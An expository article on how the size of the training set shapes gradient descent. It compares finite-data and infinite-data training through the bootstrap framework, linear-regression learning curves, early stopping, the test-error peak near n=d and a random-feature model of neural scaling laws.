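# How the size of the training set changes gradient descent: training on finite and on infinite data compared

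## What is the infinite-data limit of training?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. The standard method is gradient descent, in which each step makes the small change to the weights that would lower the error fastest. The examples come from a training set of limited size, say 50,000 labelled photographs, and training usually makes many full passes, called epochs, through the set.

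A low error on those 50,000 photographs is useful mainly if the network also does well on new ones. The infinite-data limit is an idealised form of training in which the examples never run out, so gradient descent lowers the average error over all possible inputs, weighted by how often they occur. No real training run has infinitely many examples, but the limit's equations are easier to solve, and real runs can be judged against it. If a network is trained twice from the same starting weights, once on a fixed training set and once on an endless supply of new examples, any systematic difference between the two runs is the effect of limited data.

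### Two risks and two runs

Let $x$ be an input made of $d$ numbers, $y$ the right answer for it, and $f(x;\theta)$ the output of a network with weights $\theta$. A loss function $\ell$ scores a single prediction; theorists mostly use the squared loss, $\tfrac12(y-f(x;\theta))^2$. The pairs $(x,y)$ come from a probability distribution $P$ that nobody knows in full. The population risk $R$ is the average loss over that whole distribution, and the empirical risk $\hat R_n$ is the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

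$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\ell(y,f(x;\theta)),\qquad \hat R_n(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(y_i,f(x_i;\theta)).$$

Training error is the empirical risk. Test error, the average loss on examples kept out of training, estimates the population risk. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) describes the training set as a proxy for the true distribution, and people minimise the empirical risk because they cannot compute the population risk.

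Gradient descent on the empirical risk moves the weights by $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\eta\nabla\hat R_n(\theta_k)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Make the steps smaller and take more of them, and the jumps merge into a smooth path called gradient flow. Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, point out that gradient descent is exactly the textbook Euler method for solving the flow's equation numerically, with $k$ steps corresponding to time $t=k\eta$. The finite-data and infinite-data flows differ in one symbol:

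$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla\hat R_n(\theta)\quad\text{(finite data)},\qquad\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\nabla R(\theta)\quad\text{(infinite data)}.$$

Suppose a model with a single weight $w$ predicts $wx$, where $x$ is a standard normal number and the right answer is $y=2x$ plus noise of variance 1. The infinite-data flow is $dw/dt=-(w-2)$, which takes $w$ from 0 to 2. The finite-data flow is $dw/dt=-s(w-\hat w)$, where $s$ is the average of $x_i^2$ over the training set and $\hat w$ is the slope that best fits the training points. With $n=100$, $\hat w$ typically differs from 2 by about 0.1. If $\hat w=2.1$ and $s=1$, the two weights differ by about 0.01 at $t=0.1$ and by 0.1 at the end of training. As $n$ grows, $s$ tends to 1 and $\hat w$ to 2, so the two equations become the same.

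Nobody can compute $\nabla R$ for photographs, because that would require the whole distribution. Fresh-data training instead draws a small batch of examples it has not used before at each step, and updates the weights using the average gradient over that batch. This batch gradient equals $\nabla R$ plus random noise that averages to zero and shrinks as the batch grows. Bach and Chizat note that, under suitable conditions, these noisy steps lead to the same infinite-data flow as the step size goes to zero, even with one fresh example per step. With tiny steps, the noise from many batches averages out before the weights have moved far.

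Practical step sizes are not tiny, so the noise might still push the weights somewhere else. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) prove that, for a quadratic loss with Gaussian noise added to the gradient, the noisy runs' average weights equal those of the noiseless run at every step, and more noise never lowers the expected loss. They also trained an image classifier and a small language model on fresh data with small, noisy batches, then switched to larger batches partway through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed nearly the same curve, shifted in time, as a run that used large batches from the start. They call this the "golden path" hypothesis, meaning that noise slows a fresh-data run without changing the path it follows. They acknowledge that it fails on some toy problems, and they tested it on losses and network outputs, not on the weights. This is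 decent evidence that a fresh-data run can stand in for the infinite-data limit, though it lags a little behind.

Isolating the effect of limited data requires two training runs that differ only in their supply of examples. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) compare a "Real World" run, which reuses the same $n$ examples, with an "Ideal World" run, which takes a fresh batch at every step. The architecture, step sizes, batch size and number of steps are identical. In one of their pairs, the Real World run goes through 50,000 images 100 times, and the Ideal World run goes through 5 million images once. They call the difference in test error after the same number of steps the bootstrap error.

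### The first epoch is the same in both runs

Suppose the training set holds 50,000 examples and each step draws a batch of 128 without replacement, so no example repeats within an epoch. One epoch then takes 391 steps, with 390 full batches and a last batch of the remaining 80 examples. The "reused-data" run therefore doesn't reuse any examples until step 392, when the second epoch begins.

The 50,000 examples are independent draws from $P$, and Koren, Livni and colleagues (2022) observe in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that shuffling independent draws leaves their overall distribution unchanged. For 391 batches, a shuffled training set therefore has the same distribution as a live stream of new examples. If both are fed to the same algorithm, the weights after any of those steps have the same distribution, and so does the test error. The two runs will have different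 weights, as would two fresh-data runs on different draws.

At step 200, for example, the weights depend only on the first 199 batches, so batch 200 is independent of them and its gradient averages to $\nabla R$. The second epoch begins at step 392, where the batch consists of examples that have already influenced the weights, so its gradient no longer averages to $\nabla R$ at the current weights. The analysis in *Why Does Multi-Epoch Training Help?* (2021) therefore uses standard arguments for fresh data in the first epoch and a different proof for later epochs. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) note in a footnote to *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* that one can view a run without replacement as minimising either risk, but only until the training set is exhausted.

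The argument depends on how training picks its examples. If each draw comes from the full set of 50,000, with replacement, the first repeat appears after about 280 draws on average, which is in the third batch, and about 37% of the first 50,000 draws are repeats. Training then matches the infinite-data case only approximately, though Bottou and colleagues note that when $n$ is large compared with the number of steps, nobody could tell the difference in practice. Full-batch gradient descent uses all $n$ examples at every step, so only its first step uses fresh examples. The finite-data gradient flow above also has no phase of fresh examples, and it starts close to the infinite-data flow but not equal to it.

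Vyas and colleagues point out that large language models are commonly trained in a single pass over their text, so every training step uses fresh data.

### Why the generalisation gap is zero

The generalisation gap is a model's test error minus its training error. In the infinite-data limit, the average over the training data equals the average over the distribution, $\hat R_n=R$, so the gap is zero.

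With finite $n$, the gap between training error and true error is hard to bound. For a classifier chosen before anyone collected the data, Hoeffding's inequality puts the error rate on 50,000 examples within about 0.6 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% probability. E, Ma and colleagues (2020) stress in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* that this bound does not apply to a trained network, because training chose the network using those same examples. They give the classical example of a high-degree polynomial that passes exactly through evenly spaced points on a smooth curve but can swing wildly between them, giving zero training error and huge error elsewhere.

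It is a mistake to take a zero gap between training and test error as a sign of a good model. A network with random weights has roughly no gap, and its predictions are useless. A more common mistake is to treat the gap as a measure of the damage done by limited data. If each image is given one of ten labels at random, a large network can memorise 50,000 of them, reaching 0% training error and 90% test error, a gap of 90 points. A fresh-data run also gets 90% test error, because random labels have no pattern to learn, so the bootstrap error is zero.

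*Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) states that the gap between training and test error vanishes under weak assumptions as long as training does not revisit data. Some assumptions are necessary, because Koren and colleagues construct a learning problem where one pass over the data gives a population risk close to the best possible, yet the loss on the examples just used is much worse than on new ones, by an amount that does not shrink as $n$ grows. Their construction needs a loss with sharp corners and a number of weights exponential in $n$, so it does not predict how ordinary networks behave. It does show that finite-data and infinite-data training can match in test error during the first epoch without matching in the loss on examples already used.

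### Too few neurons, too few examples, too little training

Limited data is only one reason for a trained network to miss its target. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor, $f_m$ the network with $m$ neurons that has the lowest population risk, $\hat f_n$ the network with $m$ neurons that has the lowest empirical risk, and $f_t$ the network that training has actually reached at time $t$. The excess error splits into three parts:

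$$R(f_t)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_m)-R(f^*)}_{\text{too few neurons}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f_n)-R(f_m)}_{\text{too few examples}}+\underbrace{R(f_t)-R(\hat f_n)}_{\text{too little training}}.$$

These are usually called approximation, estimation and optimisation error, as in *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017). Approximation error arises, for example, when a single neuron that computes $\max(z,0)$ is trained to fit $|x|$. The neuron outputs zero on half the line, so it cannot produce $|x|$ however long it trains and however much data it gets. Two neurons can produce it exactly, since $|x|=\max(x,0)+\max(-x,0)$. The one-weight model from earlier illustrates estimation error, because its final weight of 2.1 is the best fit to 100 noisy points but not the right slope. The same model stopped at $t=0.1$, with $w$ around 0.2, illustrates optimisation error,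 because it has trained too little.

Infinite data removes the estimation error but not the approximation error or the optimization error. So a run on fresh data can still have a high test error because the network is too small or has not trained for long enough.

The split is less clear in a large network. When a network has more weights than examples, many settings of the weights can reach the lowest empirical risk by fitting the training set perfectly, but their test errors differ. E and colleagues note that the details of the training algorithm then determine which one training reaches. The optimisation term can also be negative, because stopping before the network has fitted the noise often gives a lower population risk than training to the end. The terms also depend on each other through computing time. *Stop Wasting My Gradients* (2015) notes that limited computing time can go to new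 examples, which reduces the estimation error, or to revisiting old ones, which reduces the optimisation error.

### The two-layer network and its scalings

Most exact results concern a network with one hidden layer, which people call a two-layer network because it has two layers of weights:

$$f(x;\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden neurons has an input weight vector $w_j$ of length $d$ and an output weight $a_j$. The function $\sigma$ is fixed and nonlinear, such as $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072. With $m=1{,}000$ neurons, the network has 3,073,000 weights, about 61 for every example in a training set of 50,000.

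The factor in front of the sum determines how the network learns. Suppose every neuron shifts its input weights by a small amount $\delta$ in a helpful direction. With the factor $1/m$ and output weights of ordinary size, the output changes by about $\delta$. To change the output by 1, the input weights must therefore move by an amount of order 1, however many neurons there are. This is the mean-field regime, in which neurons move far enough to learn features of the data. With the factor $1/\sqrt m$, the same shift changes the output by about $\sqrt m\,\delta$, so each neuron needs to move only about $1/\sqrt m$. With 10,000 neurons that is 0.01, so the input weights stay close to their random starting values, which is called the lazy regime.

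The $1/\sqrt m$ scaling is an ordinary choice. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, start from random weights with variance proportional to one over the width, which makes each weight about $1/\sqrt m$ in size. The positive and negative contributions then mostly cancel, and the output starts at a moderate size at any width. Montanari and Urbani keep the $1/m$ formula and instead vary the starting size $a_0$ of the output weights. The mean-field regime corresponds to $a_0$ of order 1 and the lazy regime to $a_0$ of order $\sqrt m$, since $\sqrt m/m=1/\sqrt m$.

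Papers on wide networks often let the number of neurons $m$ go to infinity, which is separate from letting the amount of data go to infinity. In the mean-field case, a network with infinitely many neurons is a smooth distribution of neurons, and it can be trained on either the empirical risk of 200 examples or the population risk.

### Random features and the single-index model

If we freeze the input weights $w_j$ at their random starting values and train only the output weights $a_j$, we get a random feature model. The network of 1,000 neurons above would then have 1,000 trainable weights instead of 3,073,000. Because the output is linear in those weights, gradient flow under squared loss becomes a linear differential equation that can be solved analytically. *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime* (2024) recounts that Rahimi and Recht invented the model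 to approximate kernel methods with less computation. Kernel methods predict from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. The model now also serves as a stand-in for a very wide network in the lazy regime, whose input weights are trained but barely change.

Theory also needs a target to learn, and a common choice is the single-index model. The input $x$ has $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and the label depends on it only through one hidden direction $u$:

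$$y=\varphi(u\cdot x)+\varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is a vector of length 1, $\varphi$ is some nonlinear function and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Let $d=1{,}000$, let $\varphi(z)=\max(z,0)$, and let $u$ have 0.6 in its first coordinate, 0.8 in its second and zeros elsewhere. An input that begins with 1 and 2 then has the label $0.6+1.6=2.2$, up to noise, and the other 998 coordinates are irrelevant. A training algorithm starts with no idea which direction matters. In a random feature model the neurons cannot turn towards $u$, whereas in the mean-field regime they can, and the dot product $w_j\cdot u$ tracks how far each neuron has turned.

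## Why does test error stop falling when the examples run out?

In the one-weight model above, the true slope is 2 and the slope that best fits the 100 training points is 2.1. Starting from 0, the weight passes 2 at about $t=3$ and keeps climbing toward 2.1, because that lowers the training error. After it passes 2, more training makes the predictions on new inputs worse. With a different draw of the noise, the best-fitting slope could as easily have been 1.9. The weight would then stop short of 2, and the test error would fall and level off without rising. In both cases the weight ends 0.1 away from the true slope, and more training on the same 100 points would not bring it closer.

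### What can make the population risk rise

As the weights move, the chain rule gives the rate at which the population risk changes, $dR/dt=\nabla R\cdot d\theta/dt$. Putting in the two flows gives

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=-|\nabla R|^2\quad\text{(infinite data)},\qquad\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=-\nabla R\cdot\nabla\hat R_n\quad\text{(finite data)}.$$

The infinite-data rate is minus a square, so it is never positive. Training on the whole distribution can stall where the gradient is zero, but it cannot increase the population risk of any network. The finite-data rate can have either sign. It is negative when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and positive when they point in broadly opposite directions, as they do in the one-weight model between 2 and 2.1.

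The empirical gradient is the population gradient $\nabla R$ plus a sampling error $g$. On finite data, test error therefore changes at the rate $-|\nabla R|^2-\nabla R\cdot g$, which can be positive only if $g$ is longer than $\nabla R$. Early in training, the population gradient is large compared with the sampling error, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so test error falls. As the weights approach a good solution, the population gradient shrinks towards zero, but the sampling error does not.

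Fresh data removes the problem because the sampling error is new at every step and averages to zero. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, conclude that overtraining, meaning a rise in test error late in training, is impossible when a run uses each example only once. Strictly, this holds only for small steps. A step of size $\eta$ also changes the test error by a term of order $\eta^2$, which batch noise makes larger, so test error can still fluctuate in a fresh-data run with large steps.

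### Linear regression, one direction at a time

The identity for $dR/dt$ does not determine how much error remains at the end of training. Linear regression is the simplest model for which this can be calculated, and Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in the published version of the 2017 paper, derive its whole course of training. The derivation takes a few lines.

Let the input $x$ have $d$ independent standard normal coordinates, and let the label be $y=w\cdot x+\varepsilon$, where $w$ now stands for the true weights and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $s^2$. The model predicts $\theta\cdot x$, and training starts from $\theta=0$. The model's mean squared error on new examples is $|\theta-w|^2+s^2$. Training can't reduce $s^2$, so we follow the excess error $|\theta-w|^2$.

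The training inputs enter the gradient through the sample covariance matrix, $\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$. Its eigenvectors are $d$ perpendicular directions in input space, and the eigenvalue $e$ of each is the average squared size of the training inputs along it. Once we measure the weights along these directions, the gradient flow splits into $d$ separate equations:

$$\frac{d\theta_k}{dt}=e_k\,(w_k-\theta_k)+\xi_k .$$

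Here $\xi_k$ is the average, over the training set, of each example's noise times its input along direction $k$. It has variance $s^2e_k/n$, and it never changes during the run because the examples never change. Solving the equation, squaring the error and averaging over the noise gives the excess error along one direction:

$$w_k^2\,\exp(-2e_kt)\;+\;\frac{s^2}{n\,e_k}\bigl(1-\exp(-e_kt)\bigr)^2 .$$

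The first term is the part of the true weight that the model has not learned yet. It starts at $w_k^2$ and decays to zero. The second term is the noise that the model has fitted. It starts at zero and grows to $s^2/(ne_k)$. Test error falls while the first term shrinks faster than the second grows, and rises afterwards.

When an eigenvalue $e_k$ is small, the model learns slowly along the corresponding direction, since the time scale is $1/e_k$. The weight along that direction also ends up with a large error, because the training inputs barely vary along it, so a little label noise shifts the weight a lot.

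With infinite data, the sample covariance equals the true covariance, every eigenvalue is 1, and the noise term vanishes, so the excess error is $|w|^2\exp(-2t)$. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the discrete-step version, in which each step of size $\eta$ multiplies the error in every direction by $1-\eta$. A single step with $\eta=1$ therefore reaches the true weights exactly.

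A finite sample spreads the eigenvalues around 1. When $n$ and $d$ are both large, the non-zero ones fill the range between $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, with a density derived by Marchenko and Pastur (1967). Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, recover this density using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces a large random system with equations for one typical variable. The slowest time scale is the inverse of the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, or about $1/(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$. This is 2.1 for $n=10d$ and 11.7 for $n=2d$, compared with 1 for infinite data.

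If $n<d$, then $d-n$ of the eigenvalues are zero. No training example has any component along the corresponding eigenvectors, so the gradient along them is zero and the weights keep their initial values in those directions. Advani and colleagues call these directions the frozen subspace. Frozen directions cause no overtraining, but the model never learns the part of $w$ that lies in them.

The solution also shows that the two test errors stay close early in training. The eigenvalues average 1 for every $n$, so both errors start to fall at the same rate, and for small $t$ the gap between them is about $(d/n)(2|w|^2+s^2)\,t^2$. With ten examples per dimension, $|w|^2=1$ and $s^2=0.25$, the gap at $t=0.1$ is about 0.002, while the excess error is still 0.82.

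### The final error and its peak

At the end of training the first term is gone from every direction except the frozen ones. Adding up what remains, and averaging over random training sets, gives

$$s^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\quad(n>d+1),\qquad\qquad \Bigl(1-\frac nd\Bigr)|w|^2+s^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}\quad(n<d-1).$$

The results below use $d=100$, $|w|^2=1$ and $s^2=0.25$. The baseline is a model that always predicts zero, which has an excess error of 1. The final errors come from these formulas, and the lowest errors from integrating the one-direction solution over the Marchenko–Pastur density.

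| Examples $n$ | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Final excess error | Lowest excess error during training | Time of the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.76 | about 0.65 | 1.2 |
| 100 | close to 0 | unbounded | about 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.086 | 0.25 | about 0.18 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 5 |
| infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | never stops falling |

At $n=50$, half of the directions are frozen, which adds 0.5 to the final error, and fitted noise adds the other 0.26. From $n=200$ upwards, no directions are frozen and all of the final test error comes from fitted noise. The run with 1,000 examples stays close to the infinite-data run at first, with an excess error of 0.17 against 0.135 at $t=1$. By $t=5$, the infinite-data error is below 0.0001, while the finite-data error is stuck at 0.027.

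The excess error is large in the row $n=d=100$, where the range of eigenvalues reaches down to zero. In a typical draw of 100 examples, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.00003, and its direction alone contributes about 80 to the final excess error. A few draws are so much worse that the average excess error over draws is infinite.

More data can therefore make a model worse. A model trained to the end on 100 examples is far worse than one trained to the end on 50, even though nothing is wrong with the extra 50 examples. Training on 50 examples leaves the weights unchanged in the directions that are hard to estimate, whereas 100 examples give just enough information to fit all of those directions, but badly.

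The excess error also grows slowly, because the directions that cause it are the slowest to train. At $n=100$ it is 0.40 at $t=2.5$ and only about 5 at $t=1{,}000$. Someone who trains for an ordinary length of time would see a hump around $n=d$ and might never see the blow-up. In Advani and colleagues' plots of error against $n/d$, the spike grows with training time. Their formulas also closely match simulations with 300 input dimensions, at half, one and two examples per dimension.

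None of this shows in the training error, which falls throughout. With $n<d$ it goes to zero. At $n=200$ it ends at $s^2(1-d/n)=0.125$, while the full test error, including the unavoidable 0.25, ends at 0.50. The generalisation gap is therefore 0.375, which is larger than the bootstrap error of 0.25 because the model has also fitted part of the noise in its training labels. Fitting that noise lowers the training error below 0.25 but doesn't improve the test error.

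Without label noise, the second term disappears and the test error of this model cannot rise. Bordelon and Pehlevan prove this by showing that the error's rate of change is then a negative constant times the average squared error on the training examples. So in linear regression, missing directions alone can make the test error plateau but not rise.

The starting weights also affect the final error when $n<d$, because training never changes their components along the frozen directions. Starting from random weights of squared length 1 would add another 0.5 to the final error at $n=50$. Advani and colleagues therefore recommend small initial weights whenever data are scarce relative to the size of the model.

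### When to stop

If test error falls and then rises, the obvious remedy is to stop at the bottom. For a single direction the best moment has an exact formula. Write $q=\exp(-e_kt)$, so that the excess error is $w_k^2q^2+\frac{s^2}{ne_k}(1-q)^2$, and set the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero. The result is

$$t^*=\frac1{e_k}\ln\Bigl(1+\frac{w_k^2\,n\,e_k}{s^2}\Bigr).$$

The best stopping time $t^*$ is longer when the signal is strong and shorter when the noise is strong, and it grows with the logarithm of $n$. In the example above, each direction holds $w_k^2=0.01$ of the signal, so for a direction with $e_k=1$, $t^*$ is 3.7 at 1,000 examples, 6.0 at 10,000 and 10.6 at a million. Each tenfold increase in data adds about 2.3 units of useful training time, and with infinite data there is no reason to stop.

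The best time to stop differs across directions. At $n=200$ it is about 1.1 for the fastest direction and 6.1 for the slowest. A real run must stop in all directions at once, so the table's best time of 4 is a compromise.

Stopping all directions at the same time is a compromise, and the natural comparison is ridge regression, or weight decay, which adds a penalty $\frac\mu2|\theta|^2$ to the empirical risk and trains to convergence. In each direction, ridge regression keeps a fraction $e/(e+\mu)$ of the least-squares weight, while stopping at time $t$ keeps a fraction $1-\exp(-et)$. Both shrink the weights most in the slow directions. If one could stop each direction at its own $t^*$, the result would be exactly ridge regression with the best possible penalty. When the weights, inputs and noise are all Gaussian, no method does better than ridge regression with that penalty.

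Early stopping does nearly as well as ridge regression. At $n=100$ in the example, the best ridge penalty gives an excess error of 0.39 and the best single stopping time gives 0.40. Advani and colleagues found that the two methods differed by under 3% in test error at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, with the largest difference near $n=d$, though the gap grows when the initial weights are large. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove a more general result in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*: gradient flow at time $t=1/\mu$ has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with penalty $\mu$. Their bound holds at every $t$, for finite samples, with no assumption on the inputs. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) covers ordinary gradient descent with any starting weights and any schedule of step sizes, and gives conditions for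 when early stopping helps and when it does not.

Finding these best stopping times requires knowing the test error. In practice, people estimate it on held-out examples, which uses up some of the data. Even perfect stopping can help very little. At $n=1{,}000$ in the example, it lowers the excess error from 0.028 to 0.027.

### Does the linear picture carry over to networks?

A linear model with independent Gaussian inputs is very different from a neural network, so Advani and colleagues tested the predictions on networks with one hidden layer. A "teacher" network with 15 inputs and 30 hidden neurons produced 300 training examples with noisy labels, and "student" networks of many sizes learned from them. In one set of runs, the researchers trained only the output weights, which makes the student a random feature model, and used students with between 1 and 16,326 hidden neurons. In another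 set, they trained both layers, and the students included one with 34,430 hidden neurons.

With random features, overtraining was worst when the number of output weights $m$ was close to the number of examples $n = 300$, as the linear theory predicts with $m$ in place of $d$. This happens because the small eigenvalues of the hidden-layer activity roughly follow the Marchenko–Pastur pattern, reaching down to zero when $m$ is near $n$ and moving away from zero again when $m$ is much larger. A very wide network has many frozen directions and no very slow ones, so it overtrains less than a medium-sized one. With early stopping, the largest student performed best.

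Without early stopping, the result depended on the noise level. When the signal and the noise had equal variance, the best student after long training had only about 60 hidden neurons. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10, large students did well.

Training both layers gave a similar pattern, with the worst overtraining where the total number of weights matched the number of examples. However, the test error there seemed to settle at a high value instead of diverging. A test on 1,024 handwritten 7s and 9s showed the same trends more faintly, but the runs were too short to show much about late training. The linear model therefore seems to predict well where overtraining is worst, but predicts its severity poorly.

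Networks can overtrain on real image labels even though these contain little noise. Advani and colleagues point out that the part of the target that a network cannot represent behaves much like label noise. A random feature model with too few features has such a remainder even when every label is exact. In 2026 calculations, Bordelon and Pehlevan also find that test error can go up and down during training without label noise in random feature models with about as many features as examples. Without label noise, this cannot happen in plain linear regression.

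### Newer exact results

The 2020 analysis of deep networks used simplified equations for small initial weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, solve the training dynamics of networks with several layers of weights and no nonlinearity, starting from ordinary random weights, for both reused and fresh data. Training on reused data approaches gradient descent on the population risk as the training set grows, and training on fresh data approaches it as the batch grows.

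When training reuses data, the current errors on the training examples depend on how earlier steps used them. This memory effect is proportional to $d/n$ and slowly opens a gap between training and test error. It can also make the final test error higher with more data, as at $n=d$ above. With fresh data, small batches slow training but don't stop the test error from falling, as long as the steps are small enough to keep training stable.

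Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, drop the assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions, which is false for nearly all real data. In their linear model, half of the directions train more slowly than the other half, for example 100 times more slowly. They ask when the true signal stands out from the noise in the trained weight matrix, as an eigenvalue separate from all the others. A strong signal emerges and remains visible, while a very weak one never emerges. At intermediate strengths, the fast directions reveal the signal first, but the slow directions then add so much noise that it disappears again, so stopping too late loses it. This middle case does not occur when all directions train at the same speed. The detection threshold at each time is exact, but the division into three cases is a conjecture based on computed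 curves. In their simulations, the signal also appears and then disappears with power-law inputs and in nonlinear networks.

Most such calculations use non-rigorous methods from physics. Panahi (2026), in *A Gaussian Comparison Theorem for Training Dynamics in Machine Learning*, proves that the dynamical mean-field equations hold for a broad family of full-batch training methods when the data come from a mixture of Gaussians.

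Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, examine whether noisy labels make early stopping necessary. They use a classification task in which a fixed fraction of the training labels is random, and train a kernel method by gradient flow until it fits every label, including the random ones. In high dimensions the kernel behaves like a linear model plus a constant that raises each training example's similarity to itself. That constant lets the model fit an individual label with almost no effect on its predictions for other inputs.

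The formulas for the end of training then contain the factor $e/(e+b)$, where $b$ measures the size of the constant relative to the linear part. This is the ridge factor from above, so the kernel has a built-in penalty. If $b$ is too small, test error falls and then rises, so stopping early gives a lower error. If $b$ is too large, test error falls throughout training but ends high. At one value in between, training until the model has fitted all the noise gives a lower error than stopping at any earlier time, and also beats every other kernel in the family.

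The kernel theory was developed to explain an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The training set held 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars, and each car carried a random "cat" or "dog" label. Small or shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars' labels. The larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their best test performance after they had fitted every car's label, and lost almost none of it afterwards. The result held across different optimisers, batch sizes, training-set sizes and fractions of random labels. The kernel theory shows that such behaviour is possible, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová say it does not explain how a deep network comes to have the right built-in penalty. Exact theories of networks with one hidden layer, including Montanari and Urbani's, however, predict that fitting noisy labels eventually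 raises the test error.

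## How does the final test error depend on the number of examples?

In the linear regression above, all input directions vary equally, so the final error depends mainly on how $n$ compares with $d$. Once $n$ is well above $d$, the error falls roughly as $d/n$. In real data, such as photographs, a few directions account for most of the variation and thousands more contribute a little each, so no particular number of examples is enough. In practice, test error tends to fall as a power of the number of examples, often across several orders of magnitude, a pattern called a neural scaling law.

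*A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) derives such a law from a random feature model. The model describes the whole of training, so it also shows when training on a fixed dataset begins to differ from training on infinite data.

### Eigenmodes and power laws

The model treats the target as a sum of patterns in the input, $y=\sum_k w_k\psi_k(x)$. The patterns are uncorrelated with one another, and $\lambda_k$ is the average squared size of pattern $k$ over the data distribution. These patterns are called eigenmodes. If the inputs are points on a circle, for instance, the modes are waves, and $k$ counts the cycles that a wave completes on the way round. With infinite data and infinitely many features, gradient flow learns every mode separately, and the squared error left in mode $k$ at time $t$ is

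$$w_k^2\lambda_k\,\exp(-2\lambda_kt).$$

As in linear regression, the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ sets the speed of learning. The factor $w_k^2\lambda_k$, called the task power, is the amount of the target's variance that comes from mode $k$. Bordelon and colleagues let both fall as powers of $k$:

$$\lambda_k=k^{-b},\qquad w_k^2\lambda_k=k^{-a}.$$

When $a$ is large, the first few modes make up most of the target. When $b$ is large, later modes take much longer to learn. In one of the main examples, $a=1.5$ and $b=1.25$. The target's total variance is then 2.61, of which the first mode holds 38% and the modes beyond the hundredth together hold about 8%. The time scale for learning mode $k$ is $k^b$, which is 1 for the first mode, 18 for the tenth and 316 for the hundredth.

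The network being trained receives the modes only as $m$ random mixtures. Each mixture has one output weight, which starts at zero and is trained on $n$ examples.

### Averaging over the random draws

When $n$ and $m$ are limited, the modes no longer learn independently, because a finite sample makes them look correlated and the random mixtures overlap. Dynamical mean-field theory handles this by averaging over the random draws of the training set and the mixtures. Physicists developed the theory for magnets with random couplings. The primer in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) explains that it applies when the randomness stays fixed while the system evolves, as the training set and the mixtures do here.

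The method replaces the individual weights with correlation functions and response functions. A correlation function measures how the errors at time $t$ line up with the errors at an earlier time $t'$, and equals the loss when $t'=t$. A response function measures how much a small push to the system at time $t'$ still affects it at time $t$. For neural networks in general, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the result as a single representative neuron driven by random noise and by a memory of its past. The variance of the loss curve between draws shrinks as $1/n+1/m$, so the curve hardly depends on the draw when $n$ and $m$ are large. In the scaling-law model, the response functions depend only on the time elapsed since the push, so Bordelon and colleagues could solve for them exactly with a Fourier transform.

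The end of training gives the simplest result. If features are plentiful, the model learns a fraction $\lambda_kr/(1+\lambda_kr)$ of the target's weight on mode $k$, and the number $r$ follows from

$$n=\sum_k\frac{\lambda_kr}{1+\lambda_kr}.$$

The learned fractions of the modes add up to $n$, so with 128 examples they total 128. The early modes make up most of this total, but the model also learns small fractions of many later modes. With $a=1.5$ and $b=1.25$, it learns 99% of mode 1, half of mode 30 and 14% of mode 128.

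### Three bottlenecks

A rougher argument gives the exponents without solving any equations. With $n$ examples, training can determine at most $n$ combinations of the modes. With $m$ features, the network can express at most $m$ combinations. By time $t$, training has had time to learn only the modes whose time scale $k^b$ is below $t$, which are the first $t^{1/b}$. In all three cases the model learns roughly the first $k_*$ modes and misses the rest. The remaining error is the task power beyond $k_*$:

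$$\sum_{k>k_*}k^{-a}\;\approx\;\frac{k_*^{-(a-1)}}{a-1},\qquad k_*\propto n,\quad k_*\propto m\quad\text{or}\quad k_*\approx t^{1/b}.$$

Whichever resource is scarcest sets the error. This gives three bottlenecks:

$$\text{test error}\;\sim\;\begin{cases}n^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)} & \text{too few examples}\\ m^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)} & \text{too few features}\\ t^{-(a-1)/b} & \text{too little training.}\end{cases}$$

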